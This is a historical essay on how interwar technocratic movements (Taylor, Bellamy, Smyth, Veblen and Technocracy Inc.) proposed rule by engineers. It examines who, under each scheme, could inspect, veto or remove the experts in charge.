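# How interwar technocratic ideologies shaped engineers' attitudes toward democratic oversight

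## Engineers and the idea of expert rule before 1920

Technocracy is government, or control of industry, by people chosen for their technical competence rather than elected. Between 1918 and 1945, movements in North America, Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan argued for versions of it. The American movement of the 1930s called itself Technocracy, capitalised here to distinguish it from the general idea. Most of the ideas behind these movements were older. By 1920 engineers already had a method for replacing a worker's judgement with measurement, and a very popular novel had described a whole nation run as one workshop. The First World War had also given several governments a few years' practice at running industry centrally.

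Expert rule threatens democratic oversight, which is the power of people outside a technical organisation, acting through elected bodies, courts, regulators or workers' councils, to inspect it, veto its decisions or remove its leaders. For every scheme of the period, whatever its politics, we can ask who outside the organisation would hold each of these powers. This is more useful than asking whether a scheme was presented as democratic, because a surprising number were.

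### Responsibility without the last word

Engineering grew into a large profession in the decades before the First World War, as railways, steelworks, electrical firms and public works began to need people who could do technical calculations. Earlier engineers had often been independent consultants or machine shop owners, but most of the new ones worked for a salary from a company or the state. They were responsible for keeping bridges standing and furnaces running, while owners and officials decided whether to build a bridge and when to shut down a furnace.

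Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded scientific management, had been in this position himself. In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) described how he joined the Midvale Steel Company in 1878 as a day labourer and rose to foreman of the machine shop after about three years of open struggle with the machinists over how much they should produce. He then wanted to find out how long each job should take, which required permission and money from the company's president, William Sellers. Sellers agreed mainly as a reward for the extra output Taylor had already got from the men, and said he did not expect the study to produce much of value.

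Engineers were meanwhile widening what counted as engineering. Henry Towne, a manufacturer and past president of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, had written a paper called "The Engineer as an Economist". In his foreword to Taylor's *Shop Management*, he described replacing hand labour with machinery as the great industrial achievement of the nineteenth century, and improving human labour as the next one. Taylor wrote that engineers and managers knew the facts of the workplace better than any other class and were "therefore best fitted to lead" a campaign to educate the country about output. He was not proposing that they govern, but the argument that those who know the facts should lead would later be applied more widely.

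### The science of shovelling

Under scientific management, also called Taylorism, managers plan the work and use measurements to set workers' tasks. Taylor's account of shovelling at the Bethlehem Steel Company is an example.

About 600 shovellers and other labourers worked in a yard roughly two miles long. Each shoveller brought his own shovel and used it for everything, so a load might be 30 pounds of iron ore or less than 4 pounds of rice coal, which slides off the blade. Taylor's team picked two or three first-class men, paid them extra, and varied the load over several weeks while observers recorded how much each man moved in a day. The daily total peaked at a load of about 21 pounds and was lower at both 18 and 24. The team then took thousands of stop-watch readings of the separate motions, such as pushing the blade into a pile on a dirt, wood or iron floor and throwing the load a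 given distance and height.

The company stopped letting men choose their shovels. It built a tool room and stocked eight to ten kinds, small ones for ore and large ones for ashes, so that a full shovel always held about 21 pounds. Each morning every man took two slips of paper from a numbered pigeonhole. One listed the tool he should draw and where he should start. The other showed what he had done and earned the day before. If this second slip was yellow, he had missed his task and could not expect to stay in the gang for long.

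Taylor thought that men in every trade did each job in forty, fifty or a hundred different ways, because they had learned by watching one another, and that among these there was "always one method and one implement which is quicker and better". He argued that only systematic study could find it, and that planning then had to move from the worker to the management, partly because nobody can stand at a machine and sit at a desk with the records at the same time. In an ordinary machine shop those records ran to thousands of pages, and somebody had to keep them. Merkle points out in *Management and Ideology* that the changes Taylor and others promoted made more room in industry for the salaried technician.

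His more famous example, the loading of pig iron, shows how the method affected the worker's standing. A gang of about 75 men carried 92-pound bars up a plank into railway cars, averaging 12½ tons per man per day. Taylor calculated that a first-class man should load between 47 and 48 tons. His team watched the gang for several days, picked four candidates, and looked into their habits and ambitions. They chose a man Taylor called Schmidt and offered him $1.85 a day instead of $1.15. A supervisor with a watch told Schmidt when to lift, walk and sit down, because Taylor had calculated that a man carrying that weight has to be free of it for more than half the day. Schmidt was also to give "no back talk". By half past five he had loaded 47½ tons.

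If Taylor's figures are right, output nearly quadrupled while pay rose by about 60 per cent, and the labour cost per ton fell from roughly 9 cents to 4. Taylor admitted in a footnote that many people doubted anyone could load so much. He replied with a page of arithmetic and invited readers to check it. The calculations are consistent, but they rely entirely on his own figures. By his own account, only about one man in eight in the gang could keep up the pace.

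Taylor insisted that the man best suited to such work could not understand the science behind it, and he extended this claim to nearly all the mechanical trades. The claim rules out oversight by workers, because if Schmidt cannot follow the reasoning, his objection to the task carries no information. According to American Heritage's *Frederick Winslow Taylor*, union leaders first denounced the system as a speed-up that turned men into machines, but within a few years of Taylor's death in 1915 they had largely stopped opposing it and asked only for a say in what made a fair day's work. They were asking for something like a veto over the number on which everything else in the system depended.

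### From the yard to the nation

Taylor writes in his introduction that his principles for managing factories apply with equal force to "all social activities", including homes, farms, churches, universities and government departments.

The step leaves out the choice of aims. Someone must decide what a society is trying to do before anyone can say there is one best way to run it. At Bethlehem the owners had already decided that they wanted material moved cheaply, and given that aim, whether 21 pounds beats 24 is a question of fact. A church or a government department has no such agreed measure of output, and a nation has even less of one. People who want different things from a nation can accept all of the engineer's measurements and still disagree.

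One way around the difficulty is to separate ends from means, so that elected bodies choose goals and experts choose how to reach them. American civil service reformers already held a version of this view, which separated politics from administration, and Merkle traces it to the belief that management methods favor no particular values. She also finds a more ambitious belief in scientific management, that a guiding part of society has a natural right to reform national life along the lines of central planning. Both beliefs could spread between different political systems. Lenin took detailed notes on Taylor in 1916 and was openly promoting his system after the revolution.

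More than twenty years before Taylor's book, Edward Bellamy pictured the nation as a single factory in his novel *Looking Backward*. Published in January 1888, it eventually sold more than half a million copies and started a political movement, called Nationalist, to create the society it described. Its hero falls asleep in Boston in 1887 and wakes in the year 2000, where a Dr Leete explains that the nineteenth century was poor because private industry wasted wealth in four ways. Businessmen guessed at demand and mostly guessed wrong, with four or five failures to every success. Rivals worked to ruin each other. Every few years a glut brought on a crisis, and some capital and labour always stood idle. The complaint is about inefficiency at least as much as injustice, which helps explain why it could appeal to engineers as well as socialists.

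In Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward*, the nation is the only employer in the year 2000. Officials record everything that leaves the warehouses, estimate the next year's demand, and send orders to ten departments of industry. Dr Leete thinks this system is so simple that the men who run it in Washington need only "fair abilities", since the machine "all but runs itself". Workers serve in an industrial army until the age of 45, and the President of the United States is its general.

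Bellamy gave fuller answers to the three questions than many who came after him. In *Looking Backward* an inspectorate takes complaints about bad goods and insolent officials and looks for faults before anyone complains, but it works for the President and so is hardly outside the organisation. Consumers can force the production of an article by petition if they guarantee to buy enough of it. Retired members of each trade elect its head, and men outside the industrial army elect the President for five years. Serving members of the army cannot vote in either election, because that would be "perilous to its discipline". A national Congress approves or condemns the President's report, but it meets at the end of his term, too late to prevent any damage. Dr Leete is not worried about this because nobody in his society is rich enough to bribe or poor enough to take a bribe, and the long climb through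 the ranks has already tested every leader. He relies on good selection for much of the protection that a power of dismissal would otherwise provide, and later schemes relied on it more heavily.

### Gantt, the war and the word

Henry Gantt was the member of Taylor's circle who went furthest towards politics. He is now best known for a chart that sets planned work beside work done, for anything from one lathe to an entire industry, so that a manager can see what is late and why. Gantt came to think that the obstacles to efficiency lay mostly outside the workshop, with owners who ran plants for profit rather than production. In 1916 he and the writer Charles Ferguson started an organisation called the New Machine to press for a political remedy. It wanted engineers to have far more say in public affairs. It is hard to establish how they would have gained this power or who could have revoked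 it, because the main record is a rambling book by Ferguson. The group did not last. Gantt still used democratic language in 1919, the year he died, when he called on Americans to purge their economy of autocratic practices and return to the principle of service. But by autocrats he meant businessmen, and it is hard to find any check on engineers in his programme.

By then the war had made central control of a nation's industry seem much less fanciful. Germany set up an office to allocate raw materials in 1914, Britain a Ministry of Munitions in 1915, and the United States a War Industries Board in 1917. These bodies decided who got steel and what factories made with it. Planners used Gantt's charts to manage American merchant shipping. Businessmen, soldiers and civil servants held many of the senior posts, so this was never government by engineers. But engineers could see that governments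 had set prices and profits aside when the result mattered.

William Henry Smyth was a consulting engineer in Berkeley, California, who invented pumps and other machines and served as an expert witness in patent cases. In *Technocracy*, a series of essays he began in December 1918, he argued that sugar rationing and the "work or fight" rules had exposed the weakness of money, since all the private fortunes in the country could not add a pound to the sugar supply. He wrote that during the war the United States had "ceased to be a Democracy" and had become something without precedent, a nation that organised its scientific knowledge, technical talent and manpower through the national government for one agreed purpose. He named this experiment technocracy and explained it as the rule of the people, made effective through scientists and engineers acting as their servants. Occasional uses of the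 word go back to the 1890s, but Smyth usually gets the credit for its modern sense.

He seems to have meant that experts should be servants. He called democracy the rule of "un-intelligence" but still preferred it to any government based on self-interest, and he rejected control by skilled workers as firmly as control by financiers or by the masses. He thought the nation should decide its purpose by general agreement. Technical men would form a peacetime army of "honored Public Servants", from which private firms would have to recruit their experts. He complained that a scientist could share in the wealth he created only by selling himself into "virtual slavery" to people who cared about money.

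At the top, however, Smyth put a National Council of Scientists, "supreme over all other National Institutions". Its members would rise from the technical army through proven ability and recognised social worth. Smyth named nobody outside the council who could inspect it, overrule it or dismiss a member. He relied on the character of scientists as the safeguard, because he believed they want to know things and have no wish to master other people, and so can lead without controlling. Bellamy had also trusted his officials, but he had at least given the retired a vote. Since the public could not dismiss Smyth's scientists, they would be its servants in name only, and on this point his scheme is closer to what came later than his definition is.

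In the wartime experiment itself, an elected president oversaw the agencies, Congress funded them, and the War Industries Board closed within weeks of the armistice. Smyth wanted to keep the coordination but said little about the arrangements that had allowed it to end.

His definition faded quickly. During the 1920s writers attached the word to the economist Thorstein Veblen, who wanted engineers to direct industry. In February 1933 the World Socialist Movement's *Technocracy*, an attack on the new American craze, defined the word as "Government by technicians or engineers", without mentioning the people or their servants. According to a short history of the word in The New Atlantis, its use declined during the Second World War, just when, in the writer's view, a genuine technocracy was emerging.

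The socialist critic also quoted a joke by Al Smith, the former governor of New York, that the country had just finished an era of government by engineers in Washington and "the people did not seem to like it". Smith meant Herbert Hoover, a mining engineer and the outgoing president. But Hoover's government was not technocracy in the relevant sense, because voters had elected him and were able to vote him out in November 1932.

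## Veblen's argument that engineers should direct industry

Smyth trusted scientists to lead because of their character, but Thorstein Veblen based his case for engineers on their position in industry and their power to halt it. Veblen was an American economist, then best known for *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). In *The Engineers and the Price System*, which grew out of essays he wrote for the magazine the *Dial* in 1919, Veblen (1921) argued that modern industry is one connected system, that its owners profit by slowing it down, and that only technicians understand it. He concluded that if the technicians jointly refused to work, the owners' control would end.

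### A machine that its owners slow down

Veblen thought that by the twentieth century the main industries had become parts of a single mechanism, so that trouble at one point spread to the rest. Steelworks need coal, mines need railways, railways need steel, and all of them need power. He applied the claim to fuel, power, transport, metals, textiles and other mass production, and treated smaller trades as dependent on these. Such a system reaches full capacity only if somebody coordinates all of it. He admitted that it still ran tolerably well despite a good deal of mismanagement. He expected the margin for error to shrink, but would not say when it would run out.

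The owners of industry did not coordinate it, because each ran his own part for profit. They worked in what Veblen called the price system, meaning any economy that distributes goods through money and prices. He called much of their ordinary business practice sabotage. The Industrial Workers of the World, a radical American union, used that word for a "conscientious withdrawal of efficiency", in which workers slow down to win a dispute. Verso Books' *Epidemic of Sabotage* traces the definition to Elizabeth Gurley Flynn. In this sense, an owner who shuts half his plant to keep prices up is doing much the same thing as a worker who slows down to keep wages up.

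Suppose a mill can make 100 tons of steel a month for $6 a ton. To sell all of it, the owner has to charge $10 a ton, and his profit is $400. If he makes only 70 tons, he can charge $16, and his profit is $700. So he leaves part of the mill idle and lays men off, and some buyers go without steel even though they would have paid more than it costs to make.

Cutting output to raise the price works only for an owner with a large enough share of the market. A small mill that tried it would lose sales to its competitors. Veblen assumed that large firms had this power, alone or in collusion, but he also complained that they constantly wrecked one another's plans through rivalry. Both can be true of the same industry, but it is hard to tell from his essays how much of the loss he attributed to each.

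Veblen also attributed the pressure to restrict output to debt. Firms that had earned a great deal during the war had issued securities based on those earnings. The payments on these securities were fixed, so a firm risked bankruptcy if its earnings fell, and its managers had to limit output to keep prices up. He said he did not blame them, since the price system left them no choice.

*The Engineers and the Price System* lists four kinds of waste: idle plant and workers, the costs of selling, the production of "superfluities and spurious goods", and the dislocation caused by obstructing rivals and by ignorance of industry. Veblen put selling alone at about half of what consumers paid. In an earlier essay, he wrote that engineers with a reasonably free hand could raise output to between three and twelve times its current level. He did not say who had made these estimates and showed no calculation,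 whereas Taylor had printed a page of arithmetic for his pig iron. The range is also so wide that it is hard to treat as a measurement.

Veblen had a historical explanation for why the owners could not fix the problem themselves. In the early factories, the man who designed the machinery often managed the money too. As both jobs grew, different people took them on, and owners came to know less about production than the people they hired, whom they also distrusted. By 1919, the bankers behind the big corporations relied on consulting engineers to tell them what a business was worth. Veblen called the engineers the "General Staff" of industry, after the officers who plan an army's campaigns. The engineers already ran daily production, but the owners kept a veto through their power to hire and fire.

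### The strike and the soviet

Engineers could therefore end the arrangement by refusing to work under it. The engineers whose refusal would matter were a tiny fraction of one per cent of the population, but Veblen thought they could disable the country's industry within a few weeks through another conscientious withdrawal of efficiency.

The strikers would demand the end of absentee ownership, which Veblen defined as the ownership of anything industrially useful by a person who does not regularly work with it. This included all corporate shareholding, and even a man's ownership of the shop he worked in if anyone outside his household worked there too. The new regime would cancel company securities and void partnership papers and debts. Veblen pointed out that these measures would not damage any machinery.

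Veblen sketched a "soviet of technicians" (soviet is Russian for "council") to replace the owners. A small executive would combine resource engineers with spokesmen for transport and for the distribution of finished goods. It would mainly decide how much power, equipment and material each primary industry received. It would also need the railways to move the materials it allocated.

A larger staff, local councils, a number of economists and spokesmen for the branches of industry would advise the executive. Veblen wanted the economists because few engineers remembered more of economics than some outdated commonplaces. He told the planners to study distribution by the Chicago meat packers, chain stores and mail-order houses, which had already found ways to avoid the duplication of ordinary shopkeeping.

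Veblen would have barred everyone with business training, or with experience in large businesses, from all responsible posts. He argued that they had learned to measure everything in prices and so could not judge production by any other standard, though he did not think they were dishonest. He dismissed businessmen's objections much as Taylor had dismissed those of labourers, who Taylor said could not understand the science.

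Veblen drew his evidence from the war administration, where he said businessmen had protected investments even while sincerely trying to maximise output. He conceded that output per worker had still risen considerably, and presumed this was because businessmen could not control technicians and skilled workmen as closely during the emergency. That may be right, but it lets him blame businessmen for whatever went wrong and credit technicians with whatever went well, and he offers no evidence that would separate the two groups' effects.

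### Who could check the council

Under Veblen's plan, nobody outside the governing council, or "soviet of technicians", would have a right to inspect it. He wanted a long campaign of inquiry and publicity before the strike so that people would understand its purpose, but he gave the public no right to see the council's records afterwards. The owners would lose their veto, and no legislature or court would receive it. The council would be "self-selected", and Veblen mentions no terms of office or procedure for dismissing a member.

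The one real constraint on the council would be its need for popular support. Veblen insisted that the engineers would fail without the tolerant consent of the population and the active support of workers in transport and the main industries. The council would last only as long as the rank and file backed it, which nearly amounted to a requirement that it keep people well supplied. Workers could presumably bring it down with a general strike, the same means that had installed it. But a strike is a clumsy way to overrule a council, and while it might work against one that let people go hungry, it would be of little use to a town that objected to the site of a dam.

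Veblen aimed most of the book at owners and said little about control by citizens, perhaps only because his attention was elsewhere. But he plainly meant some of his criticism for governments too. He complained that "politics and investment" still decided industrial questions that engineers should settle, and he counted statesmen as well as financiers among the people who obstruct production.

In his essay on sabotage, Veblen says that governments also commit sabotage through protective tariffs and, in effect if not always by design, through rules on opium, poisons and high explosives. He says he finds no fault with such measures. But a word that covers both a cartel's price-fixing and a rule about who may sell poison is not much help in telling a bad restriction from a good one.

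Veblen ends that essay by mocking the American government for holding back mail and news during the war, and for treating its own citizens as outsiders who must not know too much. He evidently cared whether the public could find out what its rulers were doing, but he never applied this concern to his council.

### Knowing how to produce and deciding what to produce

If the rest of Veblen's argument holds, it shows that engineers know best how to produce things. His council, however, would also decide what to produce. An engineer can work out how many railway wagons or tractors a given quantity of steel will make, but not which of them the country should have. Taylor's argument has the same gap when he extends it from the yard to the nation.

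Veblen wrote that technicians know the community's "habitual need and use" of goods, as if need were a quantity they could look up. For example, in *The Engineers and the Price System* he estimated that about half of output went on wasteful superfluities. An engineer can count fancy packages but cannot establish by measurement that they are superfluous. Under the price system buyers make that judgement, and it is fair to object that this gives richer buyers more influence. Veblen's soviet of technicians would have engineers make it instead.

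Veblen could defend giving engineers this power on the ground that many people in 1919 lacked food, clothing and fuel, and no vote was needed to learn that they wanted them. He also thought engineers were unusually disinterested, because they cared about workmanship and results while owners and unions bargained for private gain. *Veblen's Placebo* (Dillard and Ruchala, 2011) examines his claim that production engineers reason in a fundamentally different way from market capitalism, and leaves open whether it is valid. There was not much evidence for the claim in 1919, because engineers had never held the power he proposed to give them. Engineers on a council that allocated all of a country's steel might soon have their own plans and positions to protect.

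Being indispensable to industry does not give anyone the right to direct it. Veblen himself said that the new order could not work without the transport workers' support. If being able to stop industry gave people the right to direct it, train drivers would have about as good a claim as engineers.

Veblen's argument was stronger when he claimed only that the owners were unfit to remain in charge. He admitted that the best the engineers could do "may not be good enough". But that claim about the owners leaves open who should replace them, and in a later essay he settled the question by declaring that "There is no third party" besides the financiers and the technicians. This is plausible as a statement about who could run a power station, but elected bodies can decide whether to build one, or dismiss the person in charge, without running it themselves. American politicians had done roughly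 that with the war agencies a year earlier.

### Prediction, programme or irony

Veblen did not expect engineers to take control of industry soon. He began the essay that describes the soviet of technicians by promising to show that there need be "no fear, and no hope" of such an overturn in America. He wrote that Americans trusted businessmen and saw technicians as "over-specialized cranks" who needed a businessman to watch them. In his account, the technicians largely agreed. They were docile and well fed, and had never planned a takeover. He had been more hopeful in an earlier essay, writing that younger engineers were becoming class-conscious and that the profession was "in a position to make the next move".

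Scholars disagree about Veblen's purpose. According to Knoedler and Mayhew (1999), in *Thorstein Veblen and the Engineers*, interpreters have generally read the book as a serious prediction of a revolution that he hoped to organise. Corey (1937), in *Veblen and Marxism*, wrote that Veblen's work took a practical revolutionary approach beginning with his essays on Bolshevism from these years. The Brooklyn Rail's *Technocracy 2.0* (2026) also treats him as an advocate. It says he saw the beginnings of the future soviet in the Technical Alliance, a research group based at the New School in New York, where he taught. Veblen's own essay, however, says that no suitable group had yet visibly formed.

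The *Dial*'s publishers sold the sabotage essay as a pamphlet, *On the Nature and Uses of Sabotage*, for five cents a copy or $30 per thousand. They evidently hoped people would hand it out, though the bulk price is better evidence of the magazine's intentions than of Veblen's.

Knoedler and Mayhew reject the usual reading and see the book as a semi-popular restatement of old ideas by a detached observer. Veblen had already contrasted technicians with businessmen in works of 1900 and 1904, and engineers had been making similar arguments since the 1880s. In their view, he must also have known that the engineers' movement was fading. Stabile (1986), in *Veblen and the Political Economy of the Engineer*, likewise finds that engineers had developed much of the analysis first and that Veblen made it more systematic, which helps explain why a radical sided with a conservative profession. Veblen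 seems less detached in Stabile (1987), *Veblen and the Political Economy of Technocracy*, which describes him as looking for a force that could bring about change and as moving his hopes from workers to engineers.

His politics are just as hard to place. *The Political Ideas of Thorstein Veblen* presents him as a philosophical anarchist, a label that fits poorly with his design for a central directorate. Parisi (2020), in *Why is there Socialism in the United States*, rejects both the sociologist Daniel Bell's charge of elitism and the label "anarcho-syndicalist". Parisi notes that Veblen saw technology as knowledge that the whole community builds up, and interprets the engineers as the vanguard of all producers. This reading makes Veblen's purpose more egalitarian, but it still gives the other producers no way to correct a self-selected vanguard.

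Veblen may not have meant the engineers literally. Bazelon (1967) remarked in a book review that for Veblen they "were a metaphor", but did not elaborate. Hodgson, in *Interpreting Veblen*, notes that Veblen claimed to be neutral while using loaded words such as "waste" and "sabotage", and allows that the claim may have been ironic. The last essay is certainly ironic in tone. Veblen keeps assuring the "Guardians" of the established order that their property is safe, "just yet". But he also sets out the preparations that a revolution would require, in enough detail to suggest that he was not merely joking.

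Veblen's argument is most naturally read as conditional: if an overturn ever came in America, it would have to come through the engineers, who showed little sign of wanting one. Readers in the Depression were less interested in the condition. In their note of January 1933, the publishers praised the last essay for its "constructive suggestions" and reported that public discussion was increasingly turning to them. By then Howard Scott, a veteran of the Technical Alliance, had his own movement.

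## Technocracy Inc. and its plan to replace elections with appointment

Veblen had only sketched his soviet of technicians. Howard Scott, who knew him in New York just after World War I, led the movement that worked out the plan in detail. The movement called its planned state the Technate. It would cover all of North America, use no money and hold no elections, and every post would go to an appointee with technical knowledge.

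Technocrats wanted to choose leaders for their competence, but they never seem to have applied that test to Scott, whose own qualifications were doubtful. According to American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia*, he seems to have had little formal education, and a government inquiry accused him of waste and shoddy work on his most notable engineering job, a wartime nitrates project at Muscle Shoals. Adair (1970) recounts in *The Technocrats 1919-1967* that Guido Marx, whom Veblen had invited from California to lecture on the engineer's role in society, met Scott and could not believe he was a trained technician.

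### From the Technical Alliance to Technocracy Inc.

Scott helped found the Technical Alliance in New York in 1919 to study how science could improve industry. Its prospectus listed 17 people, including Veblen, the economist Stuart Chase and the electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz. Veblen's colleague Leon Ardzrooni reported that nobody had consulted most of them, and that Veblen had complained about the use of his name. The Alliance completed several studies, including one of the lumber industry for the Industrial Workers of the World and a larger one of industrial waste. In the spring of 1921 a committee asked Scott to account for the group's money and hand over its books. He refused, and the Alliance broke up.

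Scott spent the next decade explaining his ideas to people in Greenwich Village. The Depression gave him a larger audience. In 1932 he was directing an Energy Survey of North America from rooms at Columbia University, with the support of Walter Rautenstrauch, who headed industrial engineering there. His colleagues included M. King Hubbert, a young geophysicist. A relief committee for architects supplied 20 or 30 unemployed draftsmen. The group planned about 3,000 charts of production, employment and energy use over the previous century, and had finished about 150 by August. That month the *New York Times* reported the group's conclusion that unemployment would rise until the industrial system collapsed.

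The *Times* ran more than 100 articles on technocracy between December 1932 and February 1933, and a West Coast publisher sold 50,000 copies of a pamphlet on it in about two weeks. The cover of *The Technocrats Magazine* (1933) presented a choice between 30 million people out of work that year and an income of $20,000 for every family. Adair cites estimates that between 13.6 and 16 million Americans were unemployed in March 1933, about half the number on the cover.

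On 13 January 1933 Scott tried to answer his critics in a speech at the Hotel Pierre in New York, before an audience of 400 and over a national radio hookup. He struggled to find words and left sentences unfinished. He also said that Technocracy had "no theory of the assumption of power", which disappointed listeners who had hoped for a programme. He later claimed that he had been ill, and at another time that someone had drugged him.

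The press had begun to turn against the Technocrats before the speech, which is often treated as the turning point. Adair reproduces Henry Elsner's count of *Times* articles that took a side. From 25 December to 14 January, 17 were against the Technocrats and 10 were for them. Over the next two weeks, 21 were against and 8 were for.

Columbia's president soon denied any academic connection with the group, and the American Engineering Council condemned it. Later that month Rautenstrauch and three colleagues resigned from the survey, saying they disagreed with some of Scott's statements. The remaining supporters split over whether to work for change or wait for the collapse. The writer Harold Loeb led the more active faction, the Continental Committee on Technocracy, which broke up in 1936. Scott and Hubbert incorporated the other faction as Technocracy Inc. in 1933.

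Technocracy Inc. lasted much longer than the craze. Its members wore grey and saluted Scott, whom they called the Chief. The size of its membership is uncertain. Scott claimed half a million members in California alone in 1934, but no one has found evidence for that figure. American Heritage puts the membership of all the technocracy clubs at perhaps a quarter of a million at their height in early 1933. Adair dates the movement's greatest strength to 1938–1940, long after most newspaper coverage had faded.

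Technocrats had first predicted the collapse for 1937 and then for some time before 1940. Technocracy Inc.'s *Technocracy in Plain Terms* (1939), a five-cent pamphlet, still predicted it "within the next very few years".

Canada banned Technocracy Inc. in 1940 because the government thought the organisation opposed the war. Police arrested several members that October, including Joshua Haldeman, a chiropractor in Regina whose grandson is Elon Musk. The government lifted the ban in 1943, after the organisation had declared its support for total conscription.

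### A government filled from above

Technocracy Inc. set out its plan in a 1934 textbook, now online as the *Technocracy Study Course* (2010). It was published anonymously, but *Technological parables and iconic illustrations* (Johnston, 2017) identifies Hubbert as the author.

Hubbert planned to divide all the work of the continent into functional sequences. Each would be one industry or public service, such as transportation, steel, education or public health, run by a single hierarchy. He expected between 50 and 100 of them, and an earlier layout had about 90. Five more sequences would have wider duties. Continental Research would decide when and where anyone could introduce a new method, and Social Relations would replace the courts. The Armed Forces would include a continental police force, Foreign Relations would deal with other countries, and Area Control would coordinate the sequences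 within each region.

The heads of the sequences together form the Continental Control, a body of about 100 with "the last word" on everything in the social system. A Continental Director leads it. The rules for filling these posts are short:

| Post | Who chooses the holder | Who can remove the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Any job within a sequence | Superiors in that sequence | Superiors, by demotion or transfer |
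| Head of a sequence | The Continental Control, from candidates whom the sequence's next-ranking officers nominate | The Continental Control |
| Continental Director | The Continental Control, from its own members | Two-thirds of the Continental Control, after bringing charges |

Under the plan, everyone stays in office until retirement or death unless they are removed or transferred. Two-thirds of the Control must agree to veto a decision of the Director. Hubbert wrote that ideas of equality and democracy had proved "unable to contribute any factors of design" for running a continent.

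Suppose the Transportation Sequence closes the ferry that crosses the Hudson at 125th Street in New York. A woman at the bottom of the structure, who takes the ferry every week to see her sister, objects.

Under Technocracy Inc.'s plan, a person with a complaint about a ferry can take it to the officials who run the service. Their superiors appointed them and can transfer them, so they have much more reason to please their superiors than the person complaining. There is no mayor or state legislator to write to, because the Technate abolishes cities and states as political units. New York becomes Regional Division 7340, a quadrangle whose south-east corner lies at longitude 73 and latitude 40. Area Control coordinates services there under orders from the Continental Control.

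She might try Social Relations, which has no juries or opposing lawyers and investigates questions by "the most impersonal and scientific methods available". But Hubbert gave it the job of keeping relations between individuals smooth, and he mentioned no power to overrule another sequence. Continental Research is more promising, since it can impose new methods on the people who run the ferries. It might listen if she has an idea for a cheaper boat, but no experiment can settle whether the ferry is worth its cost because people need to see their families.

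If the Director supports the closure, the ferry will stay shut even if she persuades 66 of the 100 members of the Continental Control. She has no say in choosing any of them and cannot threaten to vote them out. The heads of Research, Social Relations and the Armed Forces also work on the Director's immediate staff, so some of the people who would have to bring charges against a Director are close subordinates.

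Nobody outside the organisation can therefore veto a decision or remove a leader, and Hubbert gave citizens no right to inspect its records. Although he counted the entire population as members, membership gives the woman at the ferry a place in the hierarchy but no power over the people above her.

Hubbert offered one safeguard. The directors who made a decision would also have to carry it out, each in his own sequence, and he thought this would be "a serious curb upon foolish decisions". It would probably discourage them from ordering projects that could not be built, but it would do much less to stop decisions that were easy to carry out and hurt only the public, such as closing a ferry.

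The Technate resembles the society in Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward*, which Scott once discussed filming with people in Hollywood. In both societies, people stop work at 45 and everyone has an equal income. Unlike Bellamy, Hubbert did not give retired people a vote.

Scott insisted in The Technocrats Magazine that the word technocracy had "no connotation of dictatorship by the technician". Under the plan in the organisation's textbook, published a year later, only people inside the hierarchy had powers of appointment, veto or dismissal.

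### Paying in energy

The Technate would replace money with energy certificates. Technocrats reasoned that making or moving anything uses energy, which engineers can measure in fixed units, while prices rise and fall for many reasons. Their unit was the kilogram calorie, the heat that warms one kilogram of water by one degree centigrade. Ackerman, Ward and colleagues (1933) doubted in *Introduction to Technocracy* that any society before modern technology had used more than 2,000 kilogram calories per person per day. Hubbert's example of an income in the Technate was 100,000.

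The rule for setting incomes appears in words in Technocracy Inc.'s *The Energy Certificate* (1938), a pamphlet based on an article by Harold Fezer. The planners start with the energy that the continent will use in a given period. They subtract what goes into running, repairing and expanding its equipment, and into shared services such as hospitals, local transport and basic housing. They divide the rest equally among adults over 25:

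share per adult = (total energy − deductions) ÷ number of adults

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the continent uses 14 trillion kilogram calories a day, deductions take 6 trillion, and there are 80 million adults. That leaves 8 trillion, or 100,000 for each adult. If the Continental Control then raises the deductions to 10 trillion to build more dams, each adult's share falls to 50,000.

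The division is simple, but it depends on the total and the deductions, and Hubbert left the Control to choose both. These choices determine how much a society consumes now and how much it builds for later. In a democracy, elected representatives would vote on much of this in a budget.

Energy accounting is more convincing as a way to compare designs. Hubbert imagined three car tyres. The first takes 100 units of energy to make and lasts 20,000 miles, the second takes 120 and lasts 30,000, and the third takes 600 and lasts 100,000. The second is best because it uses 4 units per thousand miles, compared with 5 for the first and 6 for the third, although the third lasts longest. A manufacturer who profits from frequent replacement might well make the first. Hubbert's method gives the right answer if drivers care only about mileage, but any who would pay more for better grip need another way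 to make that known.

Each certificate would belong to one person, who could not lend, sell or save it, and would expire at the end of Hubbert's two-year accounting period. Nobody could use certificates to build up a fortune or buy a factory. Wives would receive their own income, equal to their husbands'. These are attractive features, especially by the standards of the 1930s.

In an example from the 1938 pamphlet, a man with 13,090 units buys an item that costs 23, and a machine punches the remaining 13,067 into his next certificate. He signs the used certificate, which shows his registration number, sex, workplace and job. It also shows what he bought, down to size and style, and the time of the purchase, five past nine in the evening on the 205th day of the year. All the certificates then go to a central office, which uses them to plan production. The pamphlet adds that, if necessary,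 officials can trace "an individual's movements" across the continent by his purchases. The government could thus inspect citizens in great detail without being open to inspection by them.

American Heritage objects that the energy used to provide a service is hard to measure, and that pricing goods in energy may only replace one price system with another. The second objection is not quite fair, because certificates would not circulate and their units would not change value with supply and demand. But pricing goods this way creates a different problem. A house by the sea may take no more energy to build than one beside a steelworks, and far more people will want it. If both have the same price, someone has to decide who gets the house by the sea.

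Technocrats answered that there would be plenty of everything. The plan depended on this abundance, since *Technocracy in Plain Terms* admitted that the certificates could not work under scarcity. The pamphlet put the abundance at $20,000 a year for every man, woman and child at 1929 prices. For a family of four, that would be four times the figure on the magazine cover of 1933. The pamphlet declined to give the proof in a work of that length and told readers that the statistics were available to anyone who cared to investigate.

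### The telephone company as a model

Hubbert expected people to find the Technate frightening, so he pointed out that they already relied on a similar organization, the technical side of the Bell Telephone system, which employed more than 300,000 people and kept a network running across the continent day and night. Nobody elected its engineers. People who understood a job chose someone to do it, and if they chose badly, they could soon tell and move the person elsewhere. Engineers settled arguments about circuits by experiment, because a chief engineer's order could not make a circuit work if its design violated Ohm's law.

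This is a good argument against electing telephone engineers. To extend it to a government, Hubbert had to set aside Bell's shareholders, directors and president as a "financial superstructure" that the engineers could easily do without. But these people decided what the company was for and could dismiss its managers. State commissions also regulated Bell's local rates, and in 1934, the year of Hubbert's textbook, Congress created the Federal Communications Commission to oversee telephone service between states. The example therefore shows that appointed engineers can run a network well with outside direction and oversight, but it gives little support to the view that they could do so without either.

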